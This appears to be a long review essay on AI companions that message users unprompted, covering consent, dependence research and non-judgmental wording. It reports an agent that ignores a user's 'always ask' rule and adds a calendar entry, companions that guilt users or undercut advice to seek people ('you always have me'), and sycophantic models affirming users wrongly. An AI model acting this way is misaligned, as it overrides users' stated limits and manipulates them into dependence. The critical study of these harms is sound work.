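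People can also give formal permission under pressure. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, imagines Miriam, an 88-year-old who uses GlowCap, a pill bottle that lights up when a dose is due. It can share a record of missed doses with her family if she agrees. Miriam depends on their care and may not feel able to refuse, even though they might use the record to argue that she should move to a nursing home. An employee whose manager suggests a wellbeing companion is in a similar position.

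### How far an agent should go

People can want help and still object to how much of it a system provides. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of intervention. An agent can prepare something without presenting it, suggest it for approval, or execute it without asking.

In one study, 30 people compared agents and read logs of fictional users' interactions with them. One log shows a user taking a language class who tells the agent to always ask before adding anything to the calendar. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a useful 15-minute review session at a free time without asking, then tells the user.

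When the work was equally good, participants preferred the agent that kept to the user's chosen depth in 88% of comparisons. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent went from respecting the preference to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting it. In logs where the agent behaved well, overstepped and then behaved well again, trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the last action as appropriate.

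These judgements were about other people's calendars, so real users might be more or less forgiving. In simulations, current models often got the depth wrong. Claude Opus 5, which scored highest of the nine models tested, matched the simulated user's preferred depth 52% of the time, compared with about a third for a random choice among the three depths. The language models that Oh and colleagues used as judges also rated the mismatch fairly leniently, so a company that relies on automated ratings could miss what annoyed the human participants most.

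Preferences also vary by task. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) uses a survey of 126 people to build a tool that predicts how much independence users will want a car's assistant to have for each function. *Proactive Computing* (2026) advises switching between notification, recommendation, confirmation and automation depending on the risk and the user's wishes.

These scales only partly fit companions. Suggesting a calendar entry is a mild step because nothing changes until the user approves it. But when a companion asks about someone's mood at 1:30 a.m., asking is already an intervention, and the person can't approve the question before receiving it. The equivalent of preparing would be to write the message and leave it in the app for the person to find.

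### Consent to messages that have not arrived yet

Approval for an unprompted message therefore has to come beforehand, and tapping "Allow notifications" is poor evidence of it. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients joining a long-term study agree that they may later enter trials not yet designed. *TwiC or treat?* distinguishes consent that satisfies the rules from autonomous authorisation, which respects the person's own decision. It argues that telling patients about unspecified future trials and letting them refuse doesn't achieve autonomous authorisation. A bedtime message carries much smaller risks than a medical trial, so a companion may not need to meet the same standard, but its users still face the difficulty of agreeing to something unspecified.

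Jacobs holds that people should be able to agree to both the purpose of an influence and its means. For a companion, the purpose includes what the company gains. The means include the data it uses, what it infers from them and the kind of moment it chooses. The companion might explain the means by saying, "I will use your screen time to guess when you are finding it hard to stop, and write to you then." Someone who agreed to that in the afternoon knows about the influence even if they aren't thinking about it at 1:30 a.m., so it is no longer hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense. Agreeing to sleep reminders wouldn't cover a subscription offer at the same hour.

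Most people will still struggle to imagine what they are agreeing to, since hardly any have used a system like this. A companion could show them by applying the proposed rule to a week or two of past app records and listing the messages it would have sent, with their times and wording. If the list showed messages on four nights, and the user had spent one of them on a long video call with a sister, the user would know to change the rule.

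Consent also needs renewing, because goals change. Peña-Albert and colleagues (2026), who used self-determination theory to study a digital self-control tool, recommend adapting to the readiness to change that people show through their behaviour in the app, not only to the preferences they report. Behaviour can indicate when to ask again, but it is a poor substitute for the person's answer, since a month of ignored messages could mean that they have dropped the goal or need more help with it.

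A companion can also ask at the time, before it suggests anything. In *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention*, a two-week study with older adults affected by cognitive decline, the chatbot first checked whether the person had done a healthy activity. If not, it asked whether they felt able and willing to do it later that day, and made a suggestion only if they said yes. The chatbot's opening question was still unprompted, so the person would need to have agreed to it in advance.

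## Whether unprompted contact fosters dependence

A person can agree to a companion's messages, find them useful and still come to need them more than they intended. "Dependence" covers several outcomes, some of them harmless. Suppose someone has been getting late-night messages from a companion for six months, then goes a week without the app while their phone is away for repair.

| What has developed | What happens during the week |
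|---|---|
| Functional reliance | They lose track of time and go to bed an hour late, because they had left it to the companion to notice the hour. |
| Habit | At 11 p.m. they reach for the phone without thinking, remember that it is gone and pick up a book. By Thursday they have stopped reaching. |
| Attachment | They miss the chats and look forward to having the phone back, but they work, sleep and see friends as usual. |
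| Emotional dependence | They cannot calm down after a bad day, and they turn down a dinner invitation to stay at home and get the app running on an old tablet. |

One person can show several of these at once, and none has to lead to another. Few people worry about functional reliance on an alarm clock, but such reliance becomes a problem when the tool fails or when people lose an ability they wanted to keep.

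Attachment can also be harmless. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* lists four signs of it: staying close to the companion, distress at separation, turning to it for comfort, and drawing enough confidence from it to get on with other things. The last is nearly the opposite of dependence. The paper also describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

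Researchers have questionnaires for some of these outcomes. The LLM-D12 measures dependence on a chatbot for tasks separately from dependence on it as a relationship. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale combines loss of control and emotional need in a single score, with items on preoccupation, difficulty controlling use, lost sleep, hiding one's use from others, and turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. None of the studies below measures habit separately from how often people use a chatbot. Frequency is a poor substitute, since someone can deliberately choose to chat for an hour every day.

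### What reliance looks like in real conversations

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dependence in what people wrote to their AI companions. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified or calling it more understanding than any human. They list 35 kinds of harm separately, so that researchers can check whether the behaviours and harms occur together.

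Five annotators applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63% of the conversations and at least one of the harms in 10.5%.

The 63% is not a rate of dependence. The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion, followed by sharing one's private life, which would include telling the bot that one's parents have been fighting. Behaviours closer to emotional dependence were much rarer. In five conversations a user indicated that the AI reduced their need for other people, and in one a user described returning to it despite trying to stop. Transcripts would often miss these behaviours, though, because they don't record what users do outside the chat, such as declining a dinner invitation, and half of the chat histories with usable dates covered less than three hours.

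Five conversations contained 61% of the user messages that showed any of these behaviours. If dependence is similarly concentrated, a study that reports only averages could find little of it even if a few people were severely dependent.

Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that reliance causes harm. Their list of harms also includes "dependency" and "attachment", so the two lists overlap partly by definition.

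### Waiting for the system to step in

The best evidence on functional reliance comes from a laboratory study, *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), in which 32 people answered difficult general-knowledge questions. A system used their mouse movements and skin conductance, which rises with arousal, to estimate when someone was struggling. It then offered that person an explanation written by a language model.

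Each person tried three versions. One offered help when the signals suggested difficulty, another deliberately mistimed its help, and the third offered help at random. People answered 41% of questions correctly before any help, 62% with well-timed help, 51% with mistimed help and 55% with random help.

In interviews afterwards, 22 of the 32 favoured help that the system initiated, and three wanted more control over it. When help was less frequent in a later round, one participant "kept waiting for it". Another felt relaxed in a round because the AI "would help me anyway". Liu and colleagues suggest that well-timed help could be self-reinforcing, because it builds trust and trust leads people to rely on it more.

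A companion's user might similarly keep scrolling at 1:30 a.m. because no message has arrived yet. If the companion misses the trigger, the person could stay up later than they would have without it. This is speculation, as the study lasted one session and did not test whether people did worse alone afterwards than they had at the start. Its participants also had more reason to wait for help, because they didn't know how a turbocharger works, while a companion's user can check the time themselves.

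### Trials and surveys of emotional dependence

Studies of emotional dependence often compare people who use a chatbot a lot with people who use it less. These comparisons can't show whether loneliness leads people to chat more, chatting makes them lonelier, or both. Separating these explanations requires randomly assigning how much people use the chatbot.

In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But people chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so the trial doesn't show that heavier use caused either outcome.

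The researchers did assign the topic of conversation, which makes that comparison much more informative. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how people's stated preference for discussing personal issues with a human or an AI changed.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | fell 10.3% | rose 11.6% |
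| Open-ended | fell 5.4% | rose 9.5% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

Shi and colleagues interpret this as path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make similar choices more likely later. For example, someone asks ChatGPT for help with a tense email, mentions being upset and gets a kinder reply than they expected. The next time they are upset, they think of the chatbot sooner. Because it is always available, turning to a friend begins to seem like more trouble. A companion that writes first could speed this up, because its message would arrive before the person had decided whom to contact.

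The trial supports only part of this account. Talking about personal matters probably did change what people said they preferred, but nobody observed whom they turned to afterwards. Preferring an AI for some conversations also isn't dependence, since the same person may still talk regularly with family. And all 981 participants used ChatGPT, so there was no group of non-users to compare them with.

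The 21-day Replika trial, with 183 participants, compared people who used the companion with a control group that played word games. It found no overall effect, which is the strongest evidence here against the idea that a companion quickly makes the average user lonelier. But with two groups of about 90, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. The result also provides little evidence about dependence on the bot itself.

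A third experiment had a much longer follow-up. In 2024, researchers asked 89 people to use an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, on subjects such as managing stress and personal struggles. Another 60 people carried on with their usual internet and AI use. The first group became more attached to the AI, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependence, which is a good reason to treat attachment and dependence separately.

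Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of these people a year later. They found no significant difference between the two groups in problematic use, dependence or loneliness after correcting for multiple comparisons. Because the original study had randomised the extra use, this is fairly good evidence that five weeks of it does not usually leave a large lasting effect. With groups of 69 and 45, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed smaller effects. The people who dropped out had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition, so the survey may have missed some of those most at risk.

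The rest of the follow-up is observational. Problematic use was rare, with seven of the 114 scoring above the midpoint of the scale. Stronger motivation to use AI, whether for company, escape, fun or practical help, predicted more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of that association, and frequency of use accounted for 18%.

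This suggests that designers should track why people use a companion as well as how many messages they exchange with it. But Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so either could have led to the other. The two measures also overlap, because the original problematic-use scale covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

### A year with Character.AI

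*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users, was not randomised. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

People for whom the chatbots were a bigger part of daily life at the first survey later used them more for companionship and shared more personal information with them, even after the researchers accounted for initial levels of both. This fits the idea that frequent contact can lead to a closer relationship, and unprompted messages produce frequent contact.

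Heavier use in the second survey went with lower wellbeing, and much of the link ran through time spent with other people. An increase of one standard deviation in the intensity of chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. That reduction in turn went with lower wellbeing, at a rate of about 0.14:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing

An average change of that size would be barely noticeable, although a few people could have changed more. It is also unclear what caused what, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone whose closest friends had moved away would see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps use a chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had caused none of it. The people who had used chatbots most intensively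 at the start were also less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can recover the missing answers.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of cause and effect without an experiment, by comparing Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. It matched these users with similar people who discussed ordinary chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. The Replika users' posts came to contain more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more about other people. Matching accounts for differences that show up on Reddit, but it cannot rule out that some people joined a Replika forum because their lives had just got worse.

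The experiments that randomised chatbot use found little harm on average, but heavier users in the observational studies were generally worse off. One explanation is that unhappy people chat more. Another is that harm takes longer than a few weeks to develop, or affects too few people to change the average noticeably. The present evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, and both may be partly right.

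### How writing first could add to the risk

None of these studies randomised who started the conversation, so any extra risk from unprompted messages can only be inferred from their plausible effects.

**Building a habit.** People form habits by repeating an action after the same cue until the cue alone sets it off. A message at ten every evening is an ideal cue. A sensor-triggered companion doesn't write at a fixed hour, but whatever triggers its messages could become the cue. If it checks in after two hours of scrolling, then after a few months the scrolling itself might make someone want to chat. Companions can also set up the next conversation in advance. When one student interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* left for school, the companion would say, "tonight, when you're done studying, I want to hear how it all went."

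ComPeer comes closest to testing whether unprompted messages create a habit, and it found no sign of one. Students who received unprompted messages started fewer conversations themselves than students who didn't. But a week is probably too short for a habit to form, and nobody turned the messages off afterwards to see whether students kept chatting in the evenings. Without waiting for this evidence, some lawmakers have banned companions from prompting minors to return.

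Animals and people will keep repeating an action for a long time if it is rewarded only occasionally and unpredictably, as gamblers do with slot machines. A companion's user might likewise keep checking the phone for an affectionate message. The comparison is imperfect because checking doesn't make a message arrive. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory study, erratic help with a quiz mostly left people waiting and frustrated, though such help is very different from affection.

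People can also come to expect the affection and feel hurt when it stops. One person in Nguyen and colleagues' data complained to a companion that it no longer sent "messages, gifts, flowers, and poems". The ComPeer user who took its care for granted had also come to expect it. No study cited here tests whether regular or irregular messages make people more dependent.

If a companion's message brings relief on a bad night, the person may learn to turn to the companion on the next one. In experiments described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, about as well as talking to a stranger. Over a week of daily use, the relief recurred but did not build up. Repeated relief that doesn't reduce the underlying need gives people a reason to keep coming back, but painkillers do the same, and most people who take them don't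 become dependent.

Experiments support parts of the link between messages sent at low moments and dependence. A companion can bring short-term relief, and in the OpenAI–MIT trial, personal conversations moved participants' stated preferences towards AI. Nobody has randomised whether a companion writes at a low moment or an ordinary one and then measured dependence. Companions would also struggle to identify low moments from phone data.

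Evenings spent answering a companion take time away from friends, unless the person would have been alone anyway. Zhang and colleagues' survey is consistent with this displacement, while the 21-day Replika trial found no overall effect on relationships. Neither study examined messages that arrive while someone is with other people, which is when unprompted messages could most obviously compete with them.

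A 21-year-old interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had told a Character.AI companion about a real boyfriend. While the user was visiting the boyfriend's city, the companion sent phone notifications, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" The user disliked this but stayed in the relationship with the companion. The interview doesn't establish why the messages came during the visit, and the user may have mentioned the trip in their chats. A companion with access to location data could time such a message precisely.

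### Bots that express needs of their own

A companion can make people feel that it depends on them. Another participant in those interviews described saying good morning and "I love you" to a companion, which then repeatedly asked whether the love was real. It also sent unprompted messages. The participant suspected that the platform was trying to get them to chat, but still came to think the companion might need the company more than its user did.

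*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* explains this with two motivational systems. The attachment system leads people to seek comfort when distressed, while the caregiving system leads them to give comfort when someone else seems distressed. A bot that claims to be lonely appeals to the caregiving system. Leaving it then means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to be suffering. The paper calls this caregiving-system capture.

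Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts show this kind of guilt. One user apologised for not having made enough time for a companion that had continuously expressed support and admiration. The companion had not demanded an apology, which suggests that affection alone can make some people feel obligated.

If this idea is right, appeals for care should keep people talking longer when an experiment has first made them more attached to the bot. And if such appeals lead people to replace human contact, their sense of responsibility for the bot should help explain the replacement, even after accounting for the comfort they get from it. Neither prediction has been tested. Experiments on emotional farewell tactics show that guilt and similar appeals can prolong a conversation, but staying a few extra minutes doesn't establish dependence.

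The 16 interviewees were young adults who had been in romantic relationships with companions and were recruited partly through online communities and public posts, so their accounts show that companions make these appeals but not how often. Sensor-triggered contact does not require such appeals. The same trigger could prompt a companion to send "It's past one and you wanted to be asleep by midnight," which expresses no needs, or "It's past one and I've been waiting for you," which is meant to make the person feel responsible.

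### Messages that send people elsewhere

Unprompted messages could also reduce dependence. A companion might write on Sunday afternoon, "You wanted to call your brother this week," or end a long chat by suggesting sleep. A chatbot that only answers cannot suggest either before the person has thought of it.

A little evidence suggests that companions can support human contact. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who didn't. The study tested the whole app, so it doesn't show whether suggestions to contact people made the difference. In another experiment it describes, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion, which is a reason to make such suggestions.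 The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

Individual conversations give mixed evidence. One person in Nguyen and colleagues' data followed a companion's advice to talk to other people about their problems, and said this had helped them improve. When the companion encouraged the same person to see a therapist, they replied that they couldn't afford one and were starting to hate themselves. Suggesting help that someone can't get may make them feel worse, so a companion would need to know which people and services are available to them.

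A companion can also undercut its own advice. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a user said they wanted to go out and talk to people. The companion agreed that they should, then added, "But until then, you always have me."

Nguyen and colleagues propose that the bot respond differently to different patterns of reliance. If someone keeps asking it to judge their feelings, it could first ask for their own view. If they start to describe it as the only one who understands, it could encourage other sources of support. Shi and colleagues recommend regular prompts to share a worry with a friend, relative or professional. These ideas are reasonable, but neither paper tests them. A company paid for engagement also has little reason to adopt them if they work, because people would then exchange fewer messages with the bot.

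### An experiment that could isolate the effect

To find out whether writing first makes people dependent, researchers would need to give everyone the same companion and randomise only its unprompted messages. Dependence is a long-term outcome, so a micro-randomised trial wouldn't be enough. The researchers would have to assign each person to one arrangement for several months. Three groups would answer the main questions:

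- In the first group, the companion only replies.
- In the second, it also writes first, at random times during the hours when people have agreed to hear from it.
- In the third, it writes first about as often, but when phone data meets a trigger such as late-night scrolling.

The companion should have the same memory and personality in all three groups, and the phones should collect the same data, so that monitoring itself can't explain any difference. Comparing the second group with the first would show the effect of having the companion write first. Comparing the third with the second would show whether sensor-based timing adds to that effect.

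The analysis should keep people in their original groups even if they mute the messages or delete the app. Otherwise the group that received messages might gradually lose everyone who disliked them. The analysis also shouldn't adjust for how much people chat, since extra chatting is one of the main ways the messages could cause dependence.

Researchers could measure dependence, sleep and time with other people at the start and monthly for six months. They could then switch off the unprompted messages for two weeks while the companion continued to reply. Later bedtimes would suggest functional reliance. Still opening the app at the usual hour without thinking would show habit. Missing the messages would suggest attachment, and marked distress or withdrawal from friends would suggest emotional dependence. A further week without the companion would test dependence on the bot itself, though people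 who became seriously distressed would need to be able to end it early.

A trial like this would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in average dependence. If unprompted messages raised the share of people with severe dependence from 3% to 6%, detecting that would take about 750 per group, or roughly 1,100 if a third dropped out. Detecting a rise in severe dependence matters more, since the harm may fall on a small minority.

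The result would also affect what designers should do about dependence. If people whose companion only replied became just as dependent, turning off unprompted messages would stop the interruptions but not reduce dependence.

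## What makes a message non-judgmental

A companion's message about late-night scrolling often raises something the person already feels bad about, so its wording can hurt even when they welcome the contact. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to be non-judgmental but did not define the term. A non-judgmental message describes behaviour without blaming the person for it, offers help without ordering them to take it, and does not presume that they feel a certain way or have done anything wrong.

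The first two parts of this definition resemble rules in Nonviolent Communication, the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg's method for handling conflict. According to *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the method asks people to state facts without evaluating them, and to make requests without blaming or punishing anyone who refuses. For example, "You were on Instagram until two" states a fact, while "You wasted half the night on Instagram" also criticizes the person.

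A non-judgmental message can mention a danger, but it doesn't comment on the person. Suppose someone tells the companion that they watched videos until three and have to drive to work at six. A non-judgmental reply might be "Three hours is very little sleep before a drive. Is there another way to get to work?" This is easy to confuse with being nice. "You deserved it, nobody works harder than you" is flattery, and "Staying up was the right call" is still a judgment, though a favourable one. Changing the subject avoids both but doesn't mention the risk of driving tired.

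### Thresholds as judgments

A carefully worded message can still seem judgmental, because it arrives only when someone's behaviour passes a threshold. The scenario in Zhang and colleagues' prototype is called "excessive" app use, so the system has already classified the evening's use as too much before GPT-4o writes the message. Users may never see that label, but if a companion writes after two hours of TikTok and never after two hours with an e-book, they can probably work out the standard.

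According to *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, an article about nutrition advice, people are likely to feel a greater threat to their freedom when they sense a stronger intention to correct them. Even if the message is worded gently, that feeling can lead to reactance, an urge to resist the pressure. A companion could make its messages seem less like reproaches by also writing on evenings when there is nothing to correct, but it would then interrupt the user more often.

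The judgment also depends on who sets the threshold. Take two invented users. Ana usually spends 20 minutes on social apps after midnight, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes from night to night. Ben usually spends 130 minutes, with a standard deviation of 25. A threshold based on each person's own habits might be:

personal threshold = usual time + 2 × standard deviation

| Source of the threshold | Ana gets a message after | Ben gets a message after |
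|---|---|---|
| The designer | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| The user's own baseline | 50 minutes | 180 minutes |
| The user's choice | 30 minutes, on work nights | no message, because Ben works evenings and enjoys the quiet |

The designer's rule would almost never apply to Ana and would apply to Ben on about two nights in three. It is simple to explain, but it uses the same definition of "too much" for everyone.

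A personal baseline replaces "too much" with "more than usual", which the phone can measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest adapting to personal baselines to improve the detection of prolonged sitting. But unusual behaviour may be harmless, so Ana might get a message on the night of a friend's birthday. A baseline can also miss a problem that has become usual. If Ben hated those two hours and wanted to stop, the baseline would still treat them as normal. It would also rise along with any habit that grew slowly enough.

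A threshold the user chooses still reflects a judgment, but it is the user's own. This seems the best default, perhaps with the baseline as a starting suggestion. Even then, crossing the threshold does not always mean something has gone wrong.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested *MindShift*, an Android app, with 25 young adults who had signs of smartphone addiction and wanted to cut down. The participants listed the apps they wanted to restrict. When they opened one, MindShift asked whether it was out of habit, for a purpose or to relax. They described 14% of 54,467 openings as habitual, 44% as purposeful and 40% as relaxation.

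Participants had some reason to avoid answering "habitual", since only that answer brought a persuasive message. Still, treating every opening as a lapse would have contradicted most of their accounts. In an earlier test with 12 other people, participants found the chatbot intrusive when it stepped in while they were deliberately relaxing.

### The late-night message, clause by clause

The sample message from Zhang and colleagues' prototype is kind, and its faults are mostly small. It begins, "It seems like you've been scrolling for quite a while". The phone has the exact duration, but "quite a while" gives only an impression that it was long. "Scrolling" is partly a guess, since the log records only which app was open.

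The message "Maybe your mind is trying to unwind?" guesses at the user's mental state. The guess is generous, and "maybe" makes it easy to reject. But the guess also offers an excuse, which suggests that the user needed one. If the user has actually spent two hours arguing with a sibling, they must either correct the bot or let the mistake stand.

"Just checking in" is not quite true, since the companion sent the message because usage had passed a limit. The question "how are you feeling right now?" makes no assumptions, but it asks for a personal answer from someone who hadn't started a conversation. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and had used chatbots for support. The participants valued the lack of judgment and their control over the pace of the conversation. An unprompted question about feelings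 takes away some of that control.

The message ends by offering to suggest "something relaxing" if the person is "tired but restless". This leaves the choice to them, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that the videos are already relaxing.

The following rewrites run from controlling to neutral.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Controlling | "You've been scrolling for far too long again. You must put your phone down and go to sleep." |
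| Softened | "You've been scrolling for quite a while and you're probably worn out. You could try putting your phone down and getting some sleep." |
| Neutral | "TikTok has been open for 30 minutes since midnight, which is the limit you set for work nights. I can suggest a way to wind down if you'd like one." |

Softening the controlling version removes the judgment in "far too long" and the reminder of past failures in "again", and changes "must" to "could". *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a study of organ donation campaigns, lists "you must" and "you have to" among phrases that people often find threatening, and "you could" and "consider" among supportive alternatives. But the softened message still implies that the person is worn out and that sleep is the only right answer.

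The neutral version gives the time and the app, drops the guess about tiredness, and replaces the advice with an offer. It also identifies who set the limit. If the designer had chosen it, honest wording would be "This app sends a message after two hours." Even the neutral version carries some judgment, because "limit" implies that the person has gone over something.

These three messages are illustrations, and nobody has tested them. A sensible first step would be to check that readers notice the difference. *Message Frame–Tailoring in Digital Health Communication* reports a check of this kind, in which 19 students rated health messages that had been rewritten in supportive and controlling styles. They rated the supportive messages as significantly less controlling, but that doesn't establish that either style changes what people do.

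### What experiments have found about wording

Motivational interviewing is a well-known model for non-judgmental conversation. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it as a counselling style for people with mixed feelings about change. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the person says, asks permission before giving advice, and draws out the person's own reasons for changing. A companion can ask an open question or ask permission in its opening message, but it can't reflect back an answer the person hasn't given yet. The method's success in counselling is therefore weak evidence about how well a single notification would work.

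Experiments that changed only a few words have found little effect. Smit, Zeidler and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying the Most Autonomy-Supportive Message Frame in Digital Health Communication*, gave 525 Dutch adults online advice about eating more vegetables. Some read "you could try to bring snack vegetables to work", while others read "you must bring snack vegetables to work!" The wording had no significant effect on how much participants felt the programme supported their autonomy, how relevant they found it or how they rated it overall.

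Letting people choose which plans to make did improve the overall rating. But they also received advice tailored to their choices, while the others got general advice, so the tailoring may explain some of the improvement. Everyone in the experiment already intended to eat the recommended amount of vegetables, which may have made "must" easier to accept. Smit and colleagues measured opinions of the programme, not how many vegetables people ate.

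*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), a much larger study, randomly assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to read a supportive message, a forceful and shaming one, or no message. People who read the supportive message felt less defiant than those who read the shaming one, but the difference was small, at about 0.16 standard deviations. Compared with no message, the shaming message did not increase defiance, but it did increase motivation based on guilt and other people's disapproval. Intentions to keep a distance were practically the same in all three groups.

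Both experiments tested wording separately from timing, since no sensor or trigger determined when people read the messages. Participants also knew they were in a study, which is quite different from getting an unexpected message at 1:30 in the morning.

### Matching the message to the person

MindShift changed the content of its messages but kept much the same tone. When someone reported habitual use, the app asked whether they were in the middle of an activity and whether they felt stressed, bored or neither. It then chose among four strategies: showing understanding, giving comfort, recalling a personal goal, or suggesting a different habit, and GPT-3.5 wrote the message. A simpler version used the time, place and phone use, but not the person's mental state.

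When people saw these messages, they closed the app 20.1% of the time with the matched version and 12.0% with the simpler one. When Wu and colleagues also counted people who quit at the opening question, the figures were 45.1% and 38.5% of visits, a difference that could be chance. People spent an average of 1.11 hours a day on the restricted apps with matched messages, about seven minutes less than the 1.23 hours they averaged during an initial week with only the opening question. This reduction was only marginally significant, and because the week without messages always came first, some of it may have had nothing to do with the messages.

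Both versions used the same trigger and a humorous, caring tone, so the study provides some evidence for matching content to a person's state but none about tone. MindShift also asked people how they felt instead of guessing. A companion could do the same, though users would need a few taps to answer.

A message with a caring tone can still pressure the user. One of MindShift's sample messages says that finishing tasks is crucial for an English exam. Wu and colleagues warn that reminders like this could make things worse for someone already stressed about their goals. But one participant said that a gentle tone didn't work and asked for harsher words. A companion could reasonably offer a blunt setting, since bluntness is easier to defend when the user has asked for it.

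### Questions that sound like accusations

A question can feel like blame even when it concerns a limit the person set. *StayFocused* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studied 36 students who wanted to use their phones less. The students set periods of at least 25 minutes to stay off their phones. If they tried to end a period early, one version of the app only asked them to confirm. Another asked written questions, such as why they wanted to check the phone, and a third had a GPT-3 chatbot named Alan ask similar questions.

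| Average result | Confirmation only | Written questions | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to leave, per period | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Chance of going back, per attempt | 40% | 57% | 75% |
| Periods completed | 82% | 83% | 83% |

The questions seem to have brought students back, but students with Alan also tried to leave about twice as often as those who only had to confirm. All three groups completed about the same share of their periods. In the two groups that got questions, students made 97% of their returns without answering any. Several students said the questions had made them think again, so reading one may have been enough. The extra obstacle may also have put them off leaving.

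Some students felt judged. One said the written questions "make me feel bad like I am not keeping to something I planned". Another felt that Alan was "kinda yelling", and a third objected to its "very very strong assumptions" that nobody should touch a phone while working. Those assumptions were often wrong. Of the 244 reasons students gave for checking their phones, 34% were calls or messages they wanted to make, send or answer. Asking "What do you need your phone for?" could get the same information with less suggestion of fault than asking students to justify themselves with "Why did you just check your phone?"

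The student who felt yelled at was also encouraged when Alan seemed happy and proud after a completed period. Praise for success may make the same bot's questions after a failure feel more like disappointment. Li and colleagues did not test this, because they varied whether the app asked questions and who asked them, but not the tone.

### Neutral or warm

SpeakSoftly comes closer to a test of tone, though it has nothing to do with phone sensing. It is a chat program for couples. When a language model detects verbal aggression in a message, the program holds it back and shows the sender a private prompt, which they can ignore. Chan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt with no intervention at all:

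- The basic prompt showed only the words "Verbal aggression detected".
- The neutral prompt calmly explained the problem and suggested another wording.
- The empathetic prompt gave similar guidance in a friendly voice, and rewarded people who revised their messages with thumbs-up emojis and points.

In arranged arguments among 31 people, participants rated their communication higher with either kind of guidance than with no intervention. The basic prompt made no significant difference. Though short, it isn't neutral because it labels what the person wrote and offers no help. A message such as "Excessive use detected" would have the same fault.

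Only the empathetic prompt significantly improved people's ratings of their self-reflection and understanding of their partner, but a direct comparison of the empathetic and neutral prompts found no significant difference on any measure. The results therefore don't establish Chan and colleagues' conclusion that such changes require an empathetic tone. The points and emojis may also have contributed to the improvements.

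About 70% of participants thought the empathetic prompt was the most effective. But among the 14 people who reported on real arguments, some found the neutral prompt more practical because they had little patience for long, emotional text. Someone who is tired at 1:30 a.m. may feel the same way, so a short, factual message may be a safer opening than a warm paragraph.

All three prompts had the same trigger, so this comparison at least separates their content from their timing. Zhang and colleagues' pilot didn't test content or timing on its own.

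### Warmth without automatic agreement

One objection to gentle messages is that people sometimes need to hear that they are making a mistake. A companion that always reassures them may make them feel good but leave them worse off.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for this concern in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Sycophancy here means affirming whatever a user has done. They first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

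In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those who were affirmed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

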